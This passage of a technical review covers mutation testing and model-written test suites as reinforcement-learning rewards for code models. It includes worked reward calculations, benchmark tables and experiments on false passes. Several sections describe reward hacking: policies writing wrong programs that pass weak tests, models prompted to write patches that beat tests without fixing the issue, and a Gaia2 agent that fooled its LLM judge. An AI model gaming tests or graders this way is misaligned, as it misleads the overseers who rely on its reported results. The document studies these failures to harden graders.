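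When the researchers rewarded tests even for killing mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the mutation score on HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval, fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high but the average suite grew from 6.1 tests to 14.2.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, avoid a fixed price per test. Their model writes a whole suite at once, and the trainer compares eight suites for the same function. Each suite has a quality score:

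quality = 0.2 · (share of its tests that pass on the reference solution) + 0.8 · (mutation score).

A suite also earns a bonus unless another suite in the group has higher quality with no more tests, or equal quality with fewer tests. The bonus is 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for being short.

### A reward calculated by hand

Take the parcel task with the five mutants m2 to m6, and simplify the MIST-RL reward by using a weight of 1 for every mutant, β = 1 and no score for the form of the checks. Suppose the model writes three tests in this order:

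1. fee(20) = 25 kills m2, m3, m5 and m6, for a reward of 4.
2. fee(3) = 5 kills only m2, which is already dead, for a reward of −0.5 · e^0.2 = −0.61.
3. fee(11) = 7 kills m4, for a reward of 1.

The sum is 4.39, and dividing it by √3 gives 2.53. The table compares this suite with three shorter ones.

| Suite | Mutants killed | Sum of rewards | Divided by √(number of tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fee(20), fee(3), fee(11) | 5 of 5 | 4.39 | 2.53 |
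| fee(20), fee(11) | 5 of 5 | 5 | 3.54 |
| fee(20) | 4 of 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| fee(11) | 5 of 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

Dropping fee(3) raises the reward, as intended. But dropping fee(11) as well raises it again, from 3.54 to 4.00, because of the division, even though the remaining test doesn't catch the wrong boundary. The algorithm listing in the paper's appendix omits the division, and under that version the two-test suite scores 5 and the one-test suite scores 4.

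The suite with the highest reward contains only the test fee(11) = 7. It kills all five mutants, but a program that returns 7 for every parcel also passes it. None of the mutants resembles that program, so the reward gives the model no reason to write another test.

The Ockhamareto bonus has a similar weakness. Suppose a group contains only the first three suites in the table, and the extra 0.15 goes entirely to the shortest suite that earns a bonus. The suite with fee(20) and fee(11) gets 1 + 0.15 = 1.15, and the suite with fee(20) alone gets 0.84 + 0.30 = 1.14. The better suite scores only 0.01 higher. If the function had six or more mutants and fee(20) missed just one, the shorter suite would score higher.

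A redundant test in a reward suite wastes some machine time, but a missing test lets wrong programs earn reward. A trainer could therefore penalize the model only lightly for each test it writes, then use the kill matrix to delete redundant tests.

GRPO gives the same A to every part of a suite, regardless of which tests killed the mutants. Huang and colleagues also address this limit. For each test, they take the share of mutants that it was the first to kill, subtract the average share in the suite, and multiply the result by 0.5. They add this to A for the text of that test. In the three-test suite the shares are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so the adjustments are +0.23, −0.17 and −0.07. The test at 11 kilograms, fee(11), is the only one that catches the wrong boundary, but it gets a negative adjustment because fee(20) came first. If the model had written fee(11) first, that test would have received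 +0.33. The researchers accept this bias because they want the model to write its strongest tests first.

### How much the training improved the tests

Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to write tests. They compared their further-trained model with CodeRM-8B and with Qwen3-14B, a larger general model. Each table cell gives the mutation score and the average number of tests. DS-1000 is a set of data-science tasks.

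| Tasks | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.5%, 7.61 tests | 58.7%, 5.12 tests | 74.0%, 6.14 tests |
| MBPP+ | 61.1%, 6.55 tests | 66.5%, 4.35 tests | 70.3%, 5.17 tests |
| DS-1000 | 49.1%, 7.37 tests | 53.2%, 4.95 tests | 57.9%, 5.78 tests |

The headline figures are for HumanEval+, where the mutation score rose by 28.5 percentage points (a relative gain of 63%) and the number of tests fell by 19.3%, or about one and a half tests per suite. On the other two collections, the gain over CodeRM-8B was about 9 points. The paper does not state which tasks the model trained on, so it is unclear how new the evaluation tasks were to it.

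The researchers also used the tests to choose among ten candidate programs for each HumanEval+ problem. The model wrote a suite for several of the candidates, each candidate got one vote for every suite it passed, and the one with the most votes was chosen. This method picked a correct program for 80 problems (48.78%), compared with 75 (45.73%) for CodeRM-8B. With 20 candidates, the difference fell to two problems. A much higher mutation score therefore improved the selection of correct programs only slightly.

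*TestSmith* trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three stages, because a model new to the task kills too few mutants in a large project to learn much. The model starts with single functions and simple operator changes, moves on to single functions with faults written by a language model, and finishes with repository tasks that span several files. On 500 held-out problems, the mutation score rose from 74.99% to 100%, and Pass@5, which usually means success in at least one of five attempts, rose from 56.50% to 74.19%. Since no mutants survived, a harder set would be needed to find the remaining weaknesses.

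Ockhamareto is the only one of these systems that its developers tested on a large set of wrong human programs. They trained Qwen3.5 models on about 10,500 Python functions from public code, with mutants from the tool cosmic-ray. They then evaluated the models on 2,126 other functions of the same kind and on contest problems from CodeContests, with wrong human submissions in place of mutants. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model. "Quality reward only" means GRPO without the bonus or the credit for single tests, and the MIST-RL row is the developers' reimplementation.

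| Training | Mutants killed | Human submissions caught | Tests that pass on the reference (functions) | Tests counted (functions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 11.6% | 27.6% | 2.53 |
| Quality reward only | 18.9% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 3.43 |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 32.4% | 72.7% | 4.67 |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 44.6% | 68.8% | 2.60 |

Ockhamareto killed 18.6 percentage points more mutants than MIST-RL and caught 12.2 points more human submissions, so its advantage extends beyond the kind of fault it trained on. Without the bonus for short suites, the share of mutants killed fell to 40.0%, so some pressure towards short suites helped in practice despite the weakness in the parcel example.

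The comparison favours Ockhamareto in one respect, because the researchers counted only the first five tests of each suite. Ockhamareto wrote about three tests, but the other models wrote 12 to 16 on average, so most of theirs didn't count.

Giving more credit for killing mutants also made the tests less reliable. As Huang and colleagues raised the weight of this credit from 0 to 0.75, the share of tests that passed on the reference solution fell from 77.1% to 62.5%.

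### Training an agent to test its own patches

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a coding agent to write both a patch and a test for it. The agent uses its tests to choose which of several patches to submit. The mutants are copies of the agent's own patch with changes made by fixed rules or by Claude Opus 4.8. During training, the benchmark's hidden tests determine which patches and mutants are wrong. The agent's test then earns

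killed / all + 0.5 (if it kills all) + h,

where "all" covers the mutants and the agent's other attempts that the hidden tests reject. The value of h is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. A correct patch earns 3 points, more than every other part of the reward combined can make up, so the agent can't gain by writing a strong test for a wrong patch.

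A kill counts only if an assertion (an explicit check of a result) fails, so a crash earns nothing. The trainer also rewards individual assertions. It gives each mutant one unit of credit, weighted by its class of fault (boundary, value, logic, control flow or side effect), and splits that credit equally among the assertions that detect the mutant. If the three parcel tests were assertions and all classes had equal weight, fee(11) would receive 1/3 for m2, 1/2 each for m3, m5 and m6, and 1 for m4. That would be 57% of the total, compared with 37% for fee(20) and 7% for fee(3). Unlike the first-kill rule, this method gives the most credit to the test that catches the wrong boundary, whatever the order of the tests.

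The researchers used Qwen3-Coder-30B and 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified for training, and evaluated the agent on the other 270. They had already studied all 500 issues while designing the method. The second column gives the share of issues that the agent solved at the first attempt, and the third gives the share of correct patches among those its tests accepted.

| Training | Issues solved | Accepted patches that were correct |
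|---|---|---|
| Imitation of earlier attempts only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Then a reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward, without mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Full reward, with crashes counted as kills | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The mutants account for most of the improvement in the tests. Without them, the agent judged its own patches hardly better than when it was rewarded only for correct patches. The mutants' effect on the number of issues solved is less certain, because the gap of 4.9 percentage points is 13 of 270 issues.

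Even the best version would be a poor source of rewards, because more than half of the patches that its tests accepted were wrong. The tests also rejected about a fifth of correct patches. The credit rule contributes to these rejections, since an assertion earns credit for detecting wrong programs but loses none for rejecting correct ones. When Mohsin and colleagues added a penalty for rejecting correct programs, the share of correct alternative patches that the tests accepted rose from 78% to 84%, and the tests rejected slightly more wrong patches. MIST-RL and Ockhamareto have no comparable penalty. If their mutants included m7, which rejects a weight of 0, both would reward the model for writing fee(0) = 5.

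### What models write without this training

Larger models without this training write tests that are usually correct but often weak. Each mutant in TestSuiteBench breaks one requirement. Egashira and colleagues removed the agents' tests that fail on the reference solution before counting kills. The same agents wrote the applications in a separate task.

| Agent's model | Mutants killed | Tests that pass on the reference | Reference tests that the agent's program passes |
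|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents apparently understood most of the requirements, because their programs met them. But their tests often skipped combinations of inputs or checked too little. For example, one mutant of the search tool ast-grep generates a completion script for the shell Zsh when the user requests one for Elvish. Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the commands, so the mutant passed.

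Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the reference program to run raised its share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. More reasoning had a larger effect, raising the mutation score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest one tested. Combining suites from different models added little. Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone in the same count, so the three models miss many of the same mutants.

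These figures suggest three problems for anyone who uses model-written suites as rewards:

- Wrong programs would often pass. If a policy's program broke one requirement in the way these mutants do, the best agent's suite would accept it about 44% of the time. If it broke two, and the suite caught each independently, the rate would be about 20%.
- Without a reference solution, correct programs would fail. At a validity of 96.1%, a suite of 600 tests contains about 23 invalid ones, and under an all-or-nothing reward a single invalid test can be enough to reject every correct program.
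- A reference solution written by the same model would not fully solve this. The best agent's programs fail about 8% of the reference tests, and the reference check would build those errors into the suite.

Generated tests can still work well as rewards after filtering. Ye and colleagues selected tests for contest problems based on the wrong programs the tests exposed, and they report that models trained with these tests did as well as models trained with manually curated suites. The systems that learn from mutants might also help with larger applications, but most of their results are for single functions or single issues.

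### Tests that fit one mutant generator

A model trained to write tests against one generator's mutants learns to catch the kinds of faults that generator makes. If the generator only changes operators and constants, the reward encourages the model to test boundaries but gives it little incentive to test requirements that no mutant breaks. Its mutation score can then rise even on new functions, as long as their mutants come from the same generator.

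Mohsin and colleagues measured this by training with four sources of mutants. All four include mutants made by fixed rules, and three also include mutants from a language model. After training, they kept the tests unchanged and made new mutants.

| Source of training mutants | Training tasks where the test killed every mutant | Fresh mutants caught | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 100% | 66% | 40.4% |
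| Rules and an untuned model of the policy's size | 99% | 71% | 41.1% |
| Rules and a model from the policy's family | 95% | 78% | 41.9% |
| Rules and Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% | 43.0% |

The agent with a perfect training score did worst on new mutants, so a trainer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the wrong generator.

The researchers also tested the finished agent on faults that were progressively less like its training mutants. It rejected 91% of mutants made by familiar rules, 84% of those made by new rules, 79% of those from a model it had not trained against, and 74% of wrong patches by other systems. Overfitting does not seem to explain the decline, because the agent showed almost the same decline, from 80% to 62%, before it had trained on any mutants. Training raised the rejection rate by 11 or 12 percentage points for every kind of fault, so most of the gain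 carried over to real mistakes.

Another approach replaces the fixed generator with a model that changes during training. In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) train a test-writing model and a program-writing model in turns, so the test writer is trained on the program writer's current mistakes. *ATGen* (Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses adversarial training and reports that the resulting test writer is a better source of rewards for code-writing models than earlier methods. The program writer's mistakes serve as natural mutants, and they can change as it improves. But the test writer may still miss mistakes that the program writer never makes, so developers should evaluate it on wrong programs from other models and people.

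## Whether a high mutation score protects a reward under optimization

A trainer can check a suite against mutants from several generators and wrong programs from other models, but those programs are a fixed set, and a policy in training keeps writing new ones. Each update makes the programs that passed the tests more likely, whether or not they are correct. Mutants are a sample of wrong programs near the reference solution, but training can also push the policy toward wrong programs far from it, as long as they pass.

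### A wrong program that passes a perfect suite

With tests at 3, 11 and 20 kilograms, the parcel suite kills mutants m2 to m6 and scores 100%. Suppose the policy then writes a program that never charges more than 25:

```
def fee(w):
    cost = 5
    if w > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (w - 10)
    return min(cost, 25)
```

The program calculates the correct cost for every parcel up to 20 kilograms, so it passes all three tests and earns the full reward. For a 30-kilogram parcel, it returns 25 instead of 45.

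None of the common mutation operators produces this program, because they change or delete code and the cap adds code. The coupling effect doesn't help either, since it concerns combinations of small faults and the suite has no test above 20 kilograms. A language model might write the cap as a mutant, and a new test at 30 kilograms would kill it. But a program with a cap of 45 would pass the enlarged suite. A cap at the highest fee in the tests always passes, and it is harmless only if the suite tests the heaviest parcel the task allows.

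The policy may add a maximum because many real price lists have one, even if it hasn't seen the tests and doesn't intend to cheat.

If parcel weights are whole numbers from 1 to 100 kilograms and fees are whole numbers from 0 to 200, then 201^97 different fee tables (about 10^223) pass the three tests, and only one is correct. Nearly all are absurd tables that no policy would write. The risk comes from the few wrong tables that a policy is likely to write, and from how much training raises their probability.

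### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws n mutants independently from one generator and the suite kills them all. If a share q of that generator's mutants would survive, the chance of seeing no survivors is (1 − q)^n. The largest q for which this chance is still 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test suite kills all n mutants, the true survival rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 74 mutants, the average in TestSuiteBench, that limit is about 4%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300 mutants. The formula doesn't apply if the tester wrote tests to kill those same mutants.

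Small samples leave a lot of room for error, as one task in the MBPP experiment by Zhang shows. Before training, 4 of 16 programs from the untrained model passed the task's original tests, and all four also passed the extended tests. During training, more than half of the rewarded programs on that task failed the extended tests. By Zhang's calculation, zero failures out of four are compatible with a true rate of up to 60%. (The formula above gives 53%, because it uses a one-sided interval.)

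The limit also holds only for the generator that made the mutants. Let G(C) be the share of its mutants that are program C, and P(C) the share of the policy's wrong attempts that are C. If P(C) is at most k times G(C) for every wrong program C, the policy's false-pass rate is at most k times the survival rate, because each surviving program adds at most k times as much to the first rate as to the second. With 300 dead mutants and k = 10, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If the policy sometimes writes the capped fee but the generator never does, G(C) = 0 for that program, so no value of k works and the mutants set no limit on the false-pass rate.

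A policy also gets many attempts. If a wrong attempt passes with probability 1%, the chance of at least one pass in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. To keep it under 5%, the probability per attempt would have to be below about 0.026%. Showing that with mutants would take about 11,700 of them without a single survivor, from a generator that makes the policy's mistakes in the same proportions as the policy does. Few tasks could support that many distinct mutants.

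Real attempts are not independent. If a policy always makes the same mistake on a task, its attempts pass or fail together, so extra attempts change little. The number of attempts also varies between training runs. In a stress test, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) trained a model on the same 160 repository tasks for about 230 rounds, making five attempts at each task per round, or about 1,150 attempts per task. They note that ordinary training of coding agents rarely repeats a small set of tasks for dozens of rounds.

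### How training spreads a false pass

One false pass does little harm unless training makes the same program more common. A simple model of this process divides the policy's attempts at the parcel task into three kinds:

| Kind of program | Reward | Share before training | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2% | 67% |
| Capped at 25 | 1 | 1% | 33% |
| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 97% | 0% |

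Each share p grows at the rate p(r − m), where r is the reward for that kind of program and m is the policy's average reward. Correct and capped programs get the same reward, so both grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 2 to 1. The average reward rises from 3% to 100%, but a third of the final programs are wrong.

If the policy had started with 50% correct and 1% capped programs, only about 2% of the final programs would be wrong. The same gap in the tests therefore does much more damage on tasks the policy rarely solves.

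*Rate or Fate?* analyses GRPO with similar equations and reaches a more optimistic result. It finds that the outcome depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that pass). If the difference is positive, wrong answers disappear and errors in the tests only slow learning down. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same boundary at zero.

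The parcel example starts far on the safe side, since the suite accepts every correct program and only 1 in 98 wrong ones. But training removes only the wrong programs that the tests catch, so the false positive rate among the remaining wrong programs rises toward 100%. The difference between the true and false positive rates then falls to zero, and the capped program's share stops shrinking relative to the correct program's.

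Unreliable tests can make this worse. Suppose the correct program is slow and sometimes times out on a busy machine, while a faster wrong program never does. The wrong program then has the higher average reward, and in this model it eventually displaces the correct one.

In a real policy, learning from one task also changes behaviour on others, so a policy that learns elsewhere not to add unrequested limits might drop the cap even though the parcel tests reward it. But more computing power doesn't reliably remove the harm. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with planted errors in the checker stayed less accurate than models trained with a correct checker, even when the number of attempts per problem increased greatly.

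### Prompting a model to beat the tests

A tester can search for the programs that mutants miss by prompting a model to write them. Rajan did this for 49 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model read each issue, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, then tried to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the gold patch on the same 6 to 12 further inputs and counted the task as vulnerable if any result differed.

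| Attacking model | Vulnerable tasks | Tasks where the results differ on a case stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the lines from the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. With the gold lines, the runs found 28, 29 and 28 vulnerable tasks, and 35 distinct tasks in total. The tests were the same in every run, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, much as a mutation score depends on the generator. The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the gold patch on other inputs and still be a correct fix.

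A patch written to attack a test suite can turn out to be correct, much like an equivalent mutant. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold lines, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the gold patch except for formatting and other trivial differences. If a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. A tester who counted every passing patch as a weakness in the tests would have reported gaps that do not exist.

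Careful human repair does not close all the gaps in a test suite. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch. In DeepSWE, another benchmark from 2026, 9 of 112 tasks had this problem.

These attacks are a pessimistic approximation of a policy's behavior, since a policy normally tries to solve the task and doesn't see the tests. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models wrote for DeepSWE without an attack prompt. Of these, 542 gave a different answer from the reference on a stated requirement, but most of the differences were harmless or unclear. A strict review by language models confirmed that 12 patches were wrong, or 0.9% of those that passed. Rajan treats that as a lower bound, and no person checked the verdicts.

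This 0.9% is a share of passing patches, while the 1% in the calculation above is a share of wrong attempts. The two are close if about half of all attempts pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 would pass and 4 or 5 of those would be wrong, so a little under 1% of the wrong attempts would earn the reward.

Public leaderboards show a far larger effect, but much of it comes from some tasks being easier to pass at all. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models solved the tasks vulnerable to Sonnet 5.5 more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. But the attacker could pass only 32 of the 49 tasks by any means, and those included all 28 vulnerable tasks. Combining the three attack runs left a modest difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.014).

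Mutating the solution does not test whether a policy can tamper with the grader, because the grader stays the same in every run.

### Faults that corrupted outputs find and attacks miss

Rajan also applied mutation to outputs instead of code. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. For 40 tasks, a script corrupted the reference solution's output in simple ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. Each of the 780 corrupted outputs then went through the task's real grader.

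Most of the graders, those on 35 tasks, accepted no output that was clearly wrong by more than their stated precision. Five were too loose. Four of these accepted outputs with larger errors, including a map in which every value was 34% too large. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when another required column contained no valid numbers.

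Rajan's one-shot attacks broke one task in the benchmark, but none of these five. A stronger attacker, an agent given an hour per task and told to try several approaches, failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five.

The two checks find different faults because an attacker looks for ways to avoid doing the work. A grader that accepts a 34% error still requires most of that work, so an attacker gains little from it. But under this grader, an honest attempt that gets the scale wrong earns the same reward as a correct result. Such near misses may well be more common in training than deliberate shortcuts.

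This is a good argument for mutation testing, even if mutation testing can't limit what a policy will find. The corruption script needed no language model and gives the same outputs each time, so a tester can rerun it after tightening a grader to see whether the repair worked. Rajan did so for four of the five graders, and the repaired versions rejected every listed corruption while still accepting the reference. The fifth needs an expert to decide how large an error is acceptable in that kind of map. Testing a grader by having a model attack it is harder to repeat, because the result depends on the model and varies somewhat from run to run.

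The same approach works for ordinary programs that return several values. If the parcel function returned a fee and a delivery date, a tester could alter one at a time and see whether any test failed. If none did, the tester would know that the suite doesn't check that value.

### What stronger tests do to the trained model

None of this establishes that weak tests make a trained model worse. The cleanest experiment is Zhang's comparison of MBPP's original and extended tests, in which the extended tests improved the model's results on held-out tasks by only 0.20 percentage points. Zhang registered the design and criteria before collecting the data. At 95% confidence, the gain was below 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points set in advance as the smallest gap that would matter.

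The original tests still paid for a lot of wrong code:

- The average reward during training was 8.37 points higher than with the extended tests, an increase that did not appear on held-out tasks.
- On the 77 tasks where Zhang's check before training had found false passes, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests. On the other 173 tasks, 2.1% did.
- In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extended tests, so the whole positive update went to programs that the stronger suite would refuse.

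Only about half of these failures were real mistakes, so the last two figures overstate the amount of wrong code.

The simple model above predicts that false passes persist as a share of rewarded programs, and the data roughly match. The share stayed flat in two families of models and fell slightly in the third. Zhang then trained two of the families for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no growth. That result is convincing for only one of them, because the test on the other would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

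Liu and colleagues report a larger effect on repository tasks. They collected 17,861 tasks that passed the usual check on the gold patch and the original code. A language model then wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them through the scoring program used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward.

They repaired the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. They left the issue and the gold patch unchanged, required the gold patch to keep passing, and required every added check to follow from the issue or established public behaviour. This process resembles the loop for surviving mutants, but with wrong patches instead of mutants.

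The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model twice on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. They evaluated both versions on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Tests used for training | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Training tasks mastered by step 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | At most 55.5% through step 350 | 40.9% |
| Strengthened | 59.1% at step 200 | 29.0% |

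A task counts as mastered when all eight attempts in a group pass, and the trainer then stops using it. The model trained with the strengthened tests mastered fewer tasks but scored higher on held-out ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the extra mastery under the original tests was false. Overly strict new tests could also reduce the number of mastered tasks, but they would be unlikely to raise the held-out score.

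The difference of at least 3.6 points is well above the noise from evaluation alone. With four attempts at each of 483 problems, the standard error of one score is at most √(0.25 / 1,932), or about 1.1 points. That error doesn't include variation between training runs. Most of the paper's comparisons use a single run per setting, and the results of repeated runs can overlap, as they did in the SWE-Gym experiment.

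Other results in the same paper are mixed. The researchers also filtered the 17,861 tasks down to 7,500 on which the issue, the tests and the gold patch agreed. A model trained on these did better at all five checkpoints than one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks. Their best 4-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 62.0% for one trained on unrepaired tasks from a single collection. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, both scored 38.3%. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified to choose which model version to report, which biases scores on that benchmark upward.

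*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for a similar filter. A language model agent removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved an internal model on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, but not on SWE-bench Verified. Because the filter targeted both kinds of test error as well as poor instructions, the gains can't be credited to fewer false passes alone.

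Several differences could explain why strengthened tests mattered so much more in *Arctic-SWE* than on MBPP. Every task in its experiment had tests that accepted a wrong patch, compared with about a third of Zhang's tasks. Its agent worked on whole repositories for up to 100 turns, which leaves more room for incomplete fixes than a short function does. Its models were also larger, and its single run may have been lucky. None of these experiments tested the effect of mutation score directly by training the same policy on suites that differ only in that score.

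### Checking the tests again during training

A trainer can repeat the check with little effort by using the policy's own programs as natural mutants. Zhang used the extended tests to recheck programs that had been rewarded during training, and found false passes on 74 tasks that the check before training had marked as clean. Repairing 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false passes, although some of those 18 needed repairs to the extended tests instead of the original ones.

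Labels from such checks can also correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes adjusting each update with correctness labels for a sample of responses. In small simulated problems, this produced fewer rewarded wrong answers and more correct answers. The labels have to come from something more reliable than the reward test suite, or they will contain the same errors.

Repairs based on attacks have the same statistical limit as mutants. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models repaired the graders of 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had exploited. Afterwards, 201 of the tasks (68.1%) resisted three new attempts by Opus 5. This is a large improvement across the collection, but three failed attempts on a single task are still compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

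Graders that rely on a language model's judgement may need repeated checks even more. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a simulated environment, describes an agent that learned to write outputs that made the judge accept wrong actions. The benchmark's developers stopped this by adding a general check on the style of the outputs. They also test their grader with a method close to mutation testing, altering correct actions in ways that should or should not change the grade. But small changes to a correct action would be unlikely to produce outputs like the agent's.

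A better grader reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weaker or a stronger model checking each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker checker's judgments matched a reference panel's 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger checker's matched 92% of the time. The models trained with the stronger checker gained less undeserved credit, but some of their new credit was still undeserved throughout training.

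The Qwen Team argues from experience of this kind that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy grows more capable. This claim goes further than the evidence on unit tests, since a fixed and visibly weak suite did no measurable harm in Zhang's runs. But Zhang's models were small and may not have been able to find much that their first attempts had missed.

For tasks with a reference solution and one right answer per input, a trainer can also draw new test inputs for every attempt. If parcel weights are drawn evenly from 1 to 100 kilograms, a single random weight exposes the capped program 80% of the time, because it is wrong for every weight above 20, but exposes the wrong boundary at 11 kilograms only 1% of the time. The fixed test added because of mutant m4, fee(11) = 7, catches the boundary mistake on every attempt, so the trainer should keep it alongside the random inputs.
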